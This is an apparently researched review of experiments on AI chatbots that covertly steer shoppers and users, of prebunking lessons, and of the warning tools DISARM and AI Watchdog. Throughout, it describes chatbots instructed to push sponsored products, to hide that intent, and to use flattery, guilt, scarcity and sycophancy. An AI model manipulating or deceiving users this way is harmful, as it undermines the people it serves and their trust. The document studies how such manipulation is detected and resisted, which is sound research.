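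An earlier experiment gave people a much simpler choice, between two novels by Haruki Murakami. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had 528 people in Britain discuss the novels with a GPT-4 shopping assistant and then say which they would buy. The researchers told the assistant to favour, without lying, *Norwegian Wood* in half of the conversations and *Kafka on the Shore* in the other half. They told participants that it acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

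Werner and colleagues compared the two groups and estimate that 36% of people would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it. About 61% said afterwards that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these could name the book it favoured. It still had a significant effect on their choices, though there were signs that the effect was larger among people who hadn't noticed.

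### Where shoppers stopped resisting

Most people in the American experiment did not notice the chatbot's attempt to persuade them. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, only 22.3% reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when it also had instructions to hide its intent. People who reported bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. About 80% of the books they named were sponsored, and multiplying 22.3% by 80% gives the 17.9% accuracy in the table.

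Werner and colleagues' participants may have noticed the steering more often because they had only two books to compare, had heard about the seller's preferences and could earn £2 for answering correctly. The assistant also made the favoured book conspicuous by mentioning it nearly twice as often as the other. Because the assistant steered every participant, we can't tell from the experiment how many people would have accused a neutral assistant of bias.

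Naming the promoted book is easier than identifying the technique used to promote it. Salvi and colleagues analysed the conversations and found that the chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books enthusiastically. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the others with caveats, or briefly and flatly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which techniques the chatbots used, but it suggests why people missed the steering. To notice that some books were being neglected, a shopper would have to compare how the chatbot described all of them.

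It is harder to say whether the shoppers should have objected, because the attempt to persuade them may have wronged them even if it didn't leave them with a worse book. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random from those that best matched each request, so a sponsored book was probably about as suitable as the alternatives. People could swap their book for one dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than the others.

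Some people changed their minds when the researchers explained what had happened and revealed which books were sponsored. In each of the three groups whose chatbot had instructions to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points from about 35%, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the labels identified the sponsored books without making clear that the chatbot was arguing for them.

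Both experiments also limited how a suspicious shopper could respond. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to search the web for information about the books. Werner and colleagues' participants had ten minutes with the assistant and no other adviser. Outside an experiment, a shopper who suspects bias can read reviews or ask a friend, so these results may overstate how helpless people are once they notice bias.

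Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the two experiments as evidence that detecting manipulation and resisting it may be separate problems. The British experiment is the more direct evidence, because many people noticed the steering and it still affected them. However, Werner and colleagues asked about the steering only after people had chosen a book. Some may have realised only when they read the question, too late to change their choice. Others may have noticed in time but liked the book anyway. Asking before the choice would help to separate these explanations, but it would also warn people about the steering.

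## Trials that teach people to spot manipulation techniques

Most people in the American book experiment never noticed that the chatbot was steering them. An obvious remedy is to show people what manipulation looks like before they encounter it, which psychologists call prebunking or, by analogy with vaccines, inoculation. Psychologists warn people that someone will try to mislead them and show them a weakened example with its refutation, hoping they will reject the full-strength version later.

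### From refuting arguments to teaching techniques

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He suspected that people would easily give up beliefs that hardly anyone attacks, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth regularly, because they had never had to defend them. His *Resistance to persuasion conferred by active and passive prior refutation* (1961) compared attacks that people had already seen refuted with new attacks on the same belief.

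Issue-based inoculation teaches people answers to arguments on one subject, so someone who has read rebuttals of vaccine myths gains little protection against a pension scam. Whoever writes the lesson also has to predict which false claims people will meet and be sure of the facts.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker had people read a misleading petition in which supposed experts disputed climate science. Some participants first learned how the tobacco industry had used fake experts. This lesson never mentioned the petition, but it neutralised the petition's effect.

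More than a million people have played Bad News, an online game released in 2018 that teaches six manipulation techniques instead of focusing on a single subject. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) explains that players spread misinformation on an imitation of Twitter and try to gain followers and credibility. The techniques are discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling.

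The case for teaching techniques is that misleading messages on different subjects often use the same ones. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, point out that teachers can analyse a technique without knowing which claims it will support or settling disputed facts. The lesson should also carry over to new sources, since a false choice has the same flaw whether a politician, a salesperson or a chatbot offers it. Source-focused inoculation, such as the warnings about ChatGPT in the trickle-down experiments, does not help people resist a dishonest human.

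Technique-based inoculation applies to more claims than issue-based inoculation, but its effects seem to be smaller. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found this difference in effects. They suggest that people find it easier to remember a few specific facts and to recognise the claim that those facts refute.

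### A lesson on false dichotomies

A false dichotomy, or false choice, presents two options as if they were the only ones, or as if choosing one ruled out the other. Roozenbeek and colleagues made a 90-second video about it, with the same three parts as their videos on other techniques.

The video opens with a warning that people will try to mislead the viewer in this way. It then explains the flaw, so the viewer has an answer ready. It ends with the weakened dose, a harmless and humorous example of the technique. The researchers used only fictitious, non-political examples, because a real political one might have seemed biased and put some viewers on the defensive.

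One of the test headlines shown to viewers claimed that we must either improve the education system or deal with street crime. A viewer who remembers the lesson can ask whether a government could do both. She can see that it could without knowing any crime statistics or who wrote the headline.

The same question helps the alarm customer when she reads, "Either you sign today or you leave your family unprotected." She could also fit a better lock, call another company or sign next week. But some choices do have only two options. If a council grant for alarms ends at midnight, "apply tonight or pay the full price" is accurate.

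### What the video trials found

Roozenbeek and colleagues tested five videos in six randomised trials with 6,464 participants. Each person watched either one of these or a neutral video of about the same length, then rated ten invented social media posts. For each post, they saw either a manipulative version or a neutral one with similar content, chosen at random. The researchers measured the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, and compared this gap between the groups. The table gives the effects from the first five trials as standardised differences (*d*).

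| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

All five videos helped people recognise the technique, and the one on false dichotomies helped most. When the researchers repeated the emotional-language trial a year later, they found somewhat larger effects. But the benefit shrinks from left to right across the table. The video on false dichotomies had about a third as much effect on what people were willing to share as on what they could recognise. This is to be expected, since recognition is only one of the five steps from noticing to acting.

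These participants rated the posts straight after the lesson, in a survey that asked them directly about manipulation. To test the videos in a more natural setting, the researchers showed two of them as advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours of watching, some viewers saw a single headline and picked the technique it used from four options. The researchers collected 22,632 answers from viewers and a control group with similar demographics.

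Viewers did slightly better than the control group. The difference was 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, which compares two percentages. If about half the control group had answered correctly, that would be an improvement of 4 or 5 percentage points. Before the trial, the researchers had set 0.10 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, so the overall result fell just short. The false-dichotomy video exceeded that threshold, at 0.13, while the emotional-language video reached only 0.05.

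A later advertising campaign produced a much larger figure. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. One to ten days later, they asked users whether a headline was an example of fearmongering or of a false dilemma. Of the 403 people who answered in the treated group, 59.6% correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of 403 in the control group.

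Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow random assignment, so the researchers assigned users by birth month, with those born in April, July or October as the control group. This is a sensible substitute, because people born in April are unlikely to be much better or worse at spotting manipulation than people born in June. But the researchers then polled only the treated users who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, while the control group went through no such selection. Users who watch that much of an advertisement about manipulation may already know more about it than users who swipe past. In both groups, fewer than 1% of the users shown the poll answered it.

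The question was also a weak test. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the control group did worse than chance and the treated group did only about 10 points better. Everyone saw one manipulative headline and no sound ones. People who remembered an advertisement about fearmongering might have picked that word for any headline.

Five months later, the researchers ran the poll again and found a similar gap, with 66.4% correct in the treated group and 44.0% in the control group. They think few, if any, of the same people answered both times. Scores had gone up in both groups, which suggests a different kind of user was responding. Google's Jigsaw unit funded the study and helped plan it. The campaign was cheap enough, at about $8 per thousand showings, that even a much smaller true effect could be worth having, but this study doesn't establish how large the effect is.

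### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People who flag more manipulative posts after a lesson may have become better at telling them from sound ones, or they may have become more suspicious of everything. Researchers call the ability to tell the posts apart discrimination and the general readiness to flag them response bias. They separate the two with signal detection theory, which, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*, grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every flicker on the screen will never miss an aircraft, but isn't distinguishing aircraft from noise.

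The calculation needs two percentages for each person. The hit rate is the share of manipulative posts that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound posts that the person flags by mistake. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

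The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is about 0.25 and *z*(30%) is about −0.52. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. With hits defined this way, a lower *c* means people flag posts more readily.

Suppose a person flags 60% of manipulative posts and 30% of sound ones before training. The table shows two possible results of a lesson.

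| | Manipulative posts flagged | Sound posts flagged | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the lesson | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After a lesson that only adds suspicion | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| After a lesson that improves discrimination | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

In a trial that counted only the manipulative posts, both lessons would look equally successful, because each raises the hit rate from 60% to 75%. If 100 posts in a feed of 1,000 are manipulative, either lesson leads a person to catch 15 more of them. But the lesson that only adds suspicion also makes her reject another 135 of the 900 sound posts. In the alarm company's case, those might include a true notice that the grant is about to expire.

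Extra suspicion is more of a worry because Pfänder and Altay's evidence suggests that people aren't too trusting to begin with. They collected 303 results from 67 papers on how people judge news. In 298 of these results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news. In 203, people made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

Roozenbeek and colleagues measured the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, which removes part of the problem. In the example, suspicion alone leaves the gap at 30 percentage points. But Seabrooke and colleagues warn that a change in response bias can also alter the gap. A trusting person who flags 5% of sound posts and 19% of manipulative ones also has a *d′* of about 0.78, but her gap is 14 points. If she became more suspicious and flagged 30% and 60%, the gap would grow to 30 points, though she would be no better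 at telling the posts apart.

### The dispute over inoculation games

In the original evaluation of Bad News, published in 2019, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same headlines before and after the game. Their ratings of the false headlines fell clearly and their ratings of the true ones hardly changed, which looked like better judgement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed the data from this study and four other papers on Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*.

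Players had rated the reliability of headlines on a seven-point scale, so the researchers could treat each point as a cut-off between "true" and "false" and calculate its hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting these rates gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

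In the 2019 data, the area rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, while players became clearly more willing to call headlines false. Seabrooke and colleagues attribute even this small improvement to the choice of headlines. The two true headlines had received wide news coverage, and players had already rated them near the top of the scale before the game, so those ratings had almost no room to change.

In a second experiment with 96 players, the area did not change significantly (0.73 to 0.75), and players again became more suspicious. In one trial of Go Viral!, discrimination improved from 0.86 to 0.89, but it also improved in the control group, from 0.84 to 0.86. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mostly make people distrust news in general.

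Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall.

This meta-analysis answers the criticism directly and uses the right method. Stafford's reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If they shared a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more experiments like them would not correct it. Another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion from 30 experiments with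 30,530 participants. Inoculation did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false, and it made them more likely to judge information false. Paying people for correct answers improved that ability without making them more suspicious.

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an older meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that after inoculation people rated misinformation as less credible and real information as more credible. But it combined games with other kinds of lesson. Seabrooke and colleagues observe that for the studies Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had also analysed, Lu and colleagues' own figures mostly show a drop in the credibility of real news.

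Seabrooke and colleagues then ran a new experiment to test the most impressive result for Bad News, which came from an Indian study of 1,002 people where discrimination improved by a standardised 0.45. Everyone in that study rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. The new experiment used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants, about half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order.

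This time neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly. The average area under the curve fell from 0.73 to 0.72, a standardised drop of 0.04. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.20 to a gain of about 0.12, so an improvement as large as the original one is very unlikely. A small benefit remains possible, and each test contained only two true headlines and six false ones. The order of the headlines can't fully explain the earlier success, because discrimination did not improve even among the 74 people who saw them in the original order.

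Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game may fail to improve discrimination because it gives players practice in spotting falsehood but very little in recognising what is true. The techniques it teaches may also be poor signs of false news, since reputable newspapers publish polarised coverage too. The researchers mention feedback exercises, in which people judge examples and learn whether they were right, as a possible improvement. But when other researchers added such exercises to Bad News, the gain was only 0.06.

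The evidence for the games is therefore weak. The evidence for the videos is stronger, at least for the narrower task of telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, because their trials used matched pairs of posts and found larger effects. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), a partly different team, also found in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* that a video about emotional manipulation helped people identify the technique.

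### How quickly the lessons fade

People may not encounter manipulation until weeks after a lesson on spotting it, so the lesson's effect needs to last. Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. They tested a written issue-based lesson on climate science, the Bad News game and a video on emotional language.

The written lesson protected people's belief that scientists agree about climate change when they later read a misleading petition. Its effect was 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Bad News initially lowered people's reliability ratings of false posts by 0.78, but after nine days the effect had fallen to 0.24 and was no longer significant. However, fewer people took part in the later tests, and the results were compatible with a small remaining benefit.

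Results for the video are less consistent. In the largest experiment, people who had seen it once were still better at distinguishing manipulative posts from neutral ones after 29 days. The standardised effect was 0.23, or 78% of the original effect. Yet Maertens and colleagues also write that the effects of the videos lost significance within two weeks. It seems safest to assume that the benefit lasts a month at best.

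The researchers also tested boosters, short reminders given about nine days after the lesson. One group watched the original video again, another watched a video that repeated how to spot emotional manipulation, and a third watched one that stressed the threat of misinformation without repeating the lesson. After 29 days, the effect was still at its full original size (0.44) among people reminded how to spot the technique. The repeated video (0.25) and the warning about the threat (0.26) did little better than no booster.

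Inoculation theory traditionally gave a central role to the sense of threat that a warning creates, which was supposed to motivate people to defend themselves. In these experiments, however, how much people remembered of the lesson predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. A bank that wants customers to resist false urgency would probably do better to repeat the warning signs every few weeks than to keep telling them that fraud is serious.

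### From recognising a trick to resisting it

Even a lesson that people remember may not change what they believe. Pennycook and colleagues ran five studies with 7,286 people, using headlines based on real true and false stories. They wrote both true and false headlines with and without emotional manipulation. The video helped people identify the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

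Their judgement of truth improved only when the researchers combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a message that gets people to consider whether content is accurate. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the researchers suspect that people on social media often overlook accuracy. The improvement came from increased belief in true headlines, and the prompt may have reminded people that an emotional story can still be correct.

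The video's failure on its own is unsurprising, because people can recognise a technique without knowing whether a claim is true. This is a good reason to pair such lessons with a habit of looking for evidence rather than abandon them.

People also have to remember the lesson when nobody asks them about manipulation. Psychologists call the difficulty of applying knowledge in a new setting the transfer problem. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Across four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through an imitation social media feed and shared or liked whatever they wished. Partway through, they had to watch either the emotional-language video or a video on an unrelated subject, such as bananas or curling.

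In two experiments, the feed contained real tweets, and the lesson had no meaningful effect on how often people liked or shared the emotional ones. This was a rather harsh test because the researchers had selected tweets for emotional tone rather than manipulation, so someone could learn the lesson and still share a joyful post about a holiday.

The other two experiments are more informative because they used the invented posts from Roozenbeek and colleagues' trials. When the only manipulative posts in the feed were emotional ones, the lesson reduced sharing of them, with a standardised effect of 0.16, close to the 0.21 in the original trial. When the feed also contained personal attacks, false dichotomies and other techniques, the effect on sharing disappeared. People may need to see several clear examples in a row right after a lesson to remember it, and an ordinary feed doesn't provide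 them.

Other experiments have found changes in behaviour, or at least in what people say they would do. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misinformation to 2,430 people in Britain on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced their engagement with it more effectively than tags that marked posts as false. Smith, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*, also report a reduction, but they relied on people's own accounts of how they would engage. Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 80 experiments on media literacy and concluded that success depended more on which outcome researchers measured than on the features of the lesson.

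The largest attempt to measure real behaviour failed for practical reasons. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) aimed advertisements at 967,640 Twitter accounts, tracked what their owners posted, and found no meaningful change after the inoculation video. However, because of Twitter's privacy rules, only about 7.5% of the accounts could have received an advertisement, and the researchers didn't know which ones, so even a useful effect would have been almost impossible to detect. Analyses over different periods, from one hour to several days, also produced significant results that contradicted each other, which is a good reason to distrust any field study that reports a single convenient period.

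### Conversations and AI manipulators

Nearly all of these trials used fixed posts or headlines, whereas a chatbot can react to the reader. If a customer questions its deadline, it can apologise, compliment her on her caution and bring up her children. She then has to recognise each new technique while comparing prices, and Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers found it hard to notice even simple flattery. A conversation also gives her an advantage, because she can ask the chatbot about her other options and judge the answer. Trials with fixed posts can't show whether this advantage outweighs the added difficulty.

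None of the trials above compared human manipulators with AI ones either, so they don't directly support the expectation that a lesson on techniques will work equally well against both. That expectation rests on the argument that humans and AI use the same techniques. Two experiments on knowledge of AI come closest to testing this. Spearing and colleagues put human and AI bylines on the same kind of article, but their inoculation focused on the source. Fan and colleagues' game included material on persuasion techniques, but its players met only AI agents afterwards.

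AI can also help to provide the inoculation. Linegar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write advance rebuttals of rumours about American elections. Because this inoculation was issue-based, the study provides little evidence on whether an AI tutor could teach people to recognise manipulation techniques. The main advantage of using a model is that it can draft a rebuttal of a new rumour within minutes, though someone still has to check the facts.

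To test the technique approach directly, researchers would give a randomly chosen half of the participants a lesson on techniques such as false urgency and false choices. Every participant would then have a sales conversation with either a person or a chatbot, assigned at random and following the same script. Some of the offers would have to be honest, with real deadlines, because otherwise a participant who refused everything would get a perfect score. The trial would also need to be large, because detecting a difference between the lesson's effect against humans and its effect against chatbots takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

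## Warnings during conversations with manipulative chatbots

People forget lessons about manipulation, or may not think of them while busy with something else. A warning in the chat window could help with both problems because it appears beside the manipulative reply. In 2026, two research teams tested such warnings on people talking to a manipulative chatbot. One interface, DISARM, greatly reduced the chatbot's effect on what people believed. The other, AI Watchdog, made people less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations, but the effect was clear in only one of the interface's four versions.

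### Why a conversation is harder to defend than a post

Nobody can write warnings for a conversation with a manipulative chatbot in advance, because the chatbot can change its technique with every reply. All readers of a misleading post see the same words, so a fact-checker can attach a single note to it.

Much of what the chatbot writes may also be useful. A customer who asks about wireless alarms might get an accurate explanation of how they work, good advice on where to put the sensors, and then a false claim that prices go up tomorrow. If she ignores the whole conversation, she loses the useful advice too.

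A reader who learns that a news story is false can read the correction. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that there is no established response for someone who learns that a chatbot is manipulating her, though she still has to choose an alarm.

### What DISARM shows the user

Smith and colleagues adapted their chatbot from Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), *The Hidden Puppet Master*. The chatbot has a list of 17 techniques, including guilt, flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. It also has five incentives hidden from the user: making people dependent on it, putting productivity before well-being, extracting personal data, selling things and shaping opinions. For example, it may nudge someone who asks how to manage her money towards risky investments.

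Before each reply, the chatbot writes a plan hidden from the user, choosing at most one technique and one incentive. It can't pursue the same incentive twice in a row, it drops any technique after three uses, and it backs off when the user resists. These rules make it less predictable than one that keeps repeating the same technique.

DISARM shows nothing until the chatbot's third reply, when a notice appears in the middle of the screen. The notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifies the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. DISARM also tags earlier manipulative replies, so the user can see that the pressure began while the conversation still felt ordinary.

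After a short tutorial, the interface rarely interrupts the user. Each manipulative reply has a small tag showing the type of pressure. If she clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the technique and the hidden incentive it may serve, and explains in a sentence how the technique may be influencing her. For "only two places left", it might name scarcity and a commercial incentive. A summary styled like a nutrition label shows what share of the replies used a manipulative technique, which incentives they served, and what a healthier assistant would have done.

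An earlier version also had a permanent side panel that listed every technique and incentive so far. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried it and found that these users rarely used the panel and felt overwhelmed by it. They preferred the tags, which took no effort to read. Some also said the first notice had appeared before they finished reading the reply it was about, so the final version shows it a little later.

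### The DISARM trial

The trial had 488 American participants. Each rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes," from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then picked one of a few topics they had rated low with little confidence, and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages about it while it tried to raise their agreement with the statement. A randomly chosen 238 participants saw DISARM's warnings, and the other 250 had an ordinary chat window.

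Agreement rose by an average of 15.3 points without warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% smaller increase. After allowing for differences between topics, the researchers estimated that warnings reduced the increase by 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.9 to 16.3.

The difference in points is more dependable than the 78%. People chose from topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, so some of the 15.3 points may not be due to the chatbot. This effect should be the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

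The warnings also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. On seven-point scales, people who saw warnings rated their belief in its good intentions at 3.51, against 5.02 for those who did not, and rated how ethical it was at 2.81, against 4.59. They also found the advice more biased (5.55 against 4.30) and were less inclined to act on any of it (3.23 against 4.24). The standardised effect was smaller for intention to act (0.52) than for good intentions and ethics (about 0.85). Some people may have distrusted the chatbot and still found parts of its advice worth using.

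Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their rating of the statement and ended up about equally sure of it. This was so even though belief had barely moved among people who saw the warnings and had moved by 15 points among the others.

### How people pushed back

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM into 16 kinds of response, which they grouped into five categories. A message could belong to more than one.

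- In 40.5% of messages, people simply carried on with the conversation or gave a short answer.
- In 28.4%, they disputed what the chatbot had written, for instance by questioning its logic or demanding sources ("Provide citations.").
- In 24.0%, they tried to redirect it by asking for other options or more specific advice, or by refusing a suggestion.
- In 7.0%, they expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger.
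- In 4.6%, they challenged its motives. Only eight messages told it to stop manipulating.

The large share of cooperative messages is partly due to timing and doesn't necessarily mean that many people ignored the warnings. People sent about eight messages each, and the first notice came after the third reply, so more than a third of the messages came before any warning. The researchers also didn't classify the control group's messages, so we can't tell whether DISARM made people push back more.

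People who cooperated more tended to move further towards the chatbot's position (a correlation of 0.28), while those who argued with its claims or expressed doubts tended to move less. This doesn't prove that arguing protects people, because someone who already disagrees with a chatbot is more likely to argue with it. A trial could test this by giving some users suggested replies, such as a request for the case against the chatbot's advice.

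### What might have protected them

DISARM gave people a general warning about the chatbot, named its techniques and revealed its hidden incentives all at once, so the trial can't show which of these mattered. Someone who learns that a chatbot may be trying to sell her something has good reason to doubt its claim that paid services work, even if she has never heard of scarcity or guilt appeals.

The trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that disclosing a chatbot's aim can by itself make it much less persuasive. Their chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, shifted attitudes by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with an AI label. They could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points. The label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. When a card also quoted the chatbot's instructions,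 including its aim and the order to conceal it, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

This chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence. Many people therefore seem to have discounted ordinary arguments once they knew why the chatbot was making them. Learning about the concealment may also have put them off. Discounting one-sided advocacy is sensible, but it isn't the same as spotting a trick. The wording of a disclosure probably matters too, because the "Sponsored" labels and warning in the book experiment had no significant effect on people's choices.

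Warning people about a technique in general terms may not be enough to protect them from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot took their side whatever they had done. Throughout the chat, some participants saw a banner that read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A stronger version added that this harms relationships and well-being.

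Both banners slightly lowered trust in the chatbot. Neither significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The confidence intervals do not rule out a small benefit, at most about 0.2 in standardised terms. A banner that identified the chatbot only as an AI had no detectable effect on anything Ibrahim and colleagues measured. They suggest that people may accept a general warning while assuming that it applies to others. DISARM makes this harder to assume by highlighting a phrase in a reply the user has just read.

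DISARM might also work by making people generally distrustful rather than better able to tell manipulation from sound advice. Both explanations would produce the same results in this trial, because every participant talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim. The researchers would have needed to include an honest chatbot to tell them apart.

Distrust may have spread to AI assistants in general, though the evidence is slight. After the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation, people again rated whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Agreement had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18 in the DISARM group, but only from 4.60 to 4.54 in the control group. Ratings on three other questions about AI assistants fell by similar amounts in both groups.

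The trial also tested DISARM under ideal conditions. The warnings came from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would not share. The researchers abandoned an attempt to detect the techniques from the text alone, and a product that had to do so would miss some manipulation and raise false alarms. Participants also had to send at least seven messages, whereas a real user can close the window, which may be the best response.

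### AI Watchdog

AI Watchdog uses a separate language model to estimate whether each exchange in a chat is manipulative. When the model detects manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 Americans who used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to prepare a presentation on social media.

The chatbot used five techniques at fixed points in each task. It flattered the user, favoured one brand, claimed to have human memories or feelings, slipped in a subject the user hadn't raised, and encouraged people to disregard risks to their health or privacy. After each reply that used a technique, people decided whether to follow the chatbot's recommendation. In one case it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Participants could check the prices and ratings on Google.

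The researchers compared five groups of 30. Two groups read a briefing on the five techniques beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups got live warnings that named the suspected technique and included a question about the exchange. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write an answer before continuing.

| Version | Recommendations followed | Manipulative replies that users flagged |
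| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required an answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible live warning significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. The reduction was 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 points based on the standard deviations in the paper. Half of the people without warnings chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible live warning, but the groups had 30 people each, so these figures represent 15 people and four people.

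The other versions may work too. Both briefing groups followed recommendations about 12 points less often than the group without warnings, and a trial this small can easily miss a real difference of that size. The gap between the two kinds of live warning was not significant either (p = .194), so designers can't conclude from this trial that making people write an answer helps or does harm.

Every message had a button for flagging manipulation, but 120 of the 150 participants never flagged a manipulative reply. The dismissible warning didn't change this, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues see as more evidence that recognizing manipulation and resisting it may be separate. People may also have seen no point in flagging a reply after a warning about it had already appeared. However, they didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards either, which fits the researchers' explanation better.

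Across all groups, people followed 77.0% of the recommendations that came with flattery, the highest rate for any technique, and flagged only 4.0% of the flattering replies. They flagged claims of human experience most often (14.0%) but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with such claims. They flagged changes of subject and risky advice least often (2.0% each).

Each flattering reply combined a compliment with a suggestion, and people may have accepted the suggestion because it was a good one. The results therefore don't establish that flattery is the most powerful technique. The researchers would need to offer the same suggestion without the compliment to measure the compliment's effect. Favouring a brand worked least often (29.3%), perhaps because people could compare two named options.

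False alarms were common. The figures for the group with dismissible warnings imply about 13 warnings per person in 28 replies, about four of them on replies meant to be harmless. People also made choices after some harmless replies, so the researchers could check whether the warnings made people less likely to follow ordinary suggestions, but their measure of compliance covers only the manipulative replies.

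### Comparing the two designs

| Design choice | DISARM | AI Watchdog, dismissible version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | First notice after the third reply, then a tag on each manipulative reply | As soon as the model detects a technique |
| Detail | Type of pressure always visible, with the phrase, technique and explanation on request | Name of the suspected technique and a question about the exchange |
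| Interruption | One compulsory notice and a tutorial | An alert each time, which the user can dismiss |
| What it discloses | Techniques and hidden incentives | Techniques |
| Source of the warnings | The chatbot's own plan | A separate model that reads the conversation |

AI Watchdog can warn people before their first decision, whereas a DISARM user might already have agreed to something by the third reply. But by then DISARM can show her a pattern, which may be more convincing than a warning about a single sentence. A designer could combine the two by putting a small tag on the first manipulative reply and saving the compulsory notice for repeated pressure.

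Thirteen warnings in one session would probably become tiresome. Smith and colleagues chose a single compulsory warning partly because computer security research has found that people stop noticing repeated ones. Neither trial followed people for more than one session, so we don't know how soon they would stop noticing the warnings in either design.

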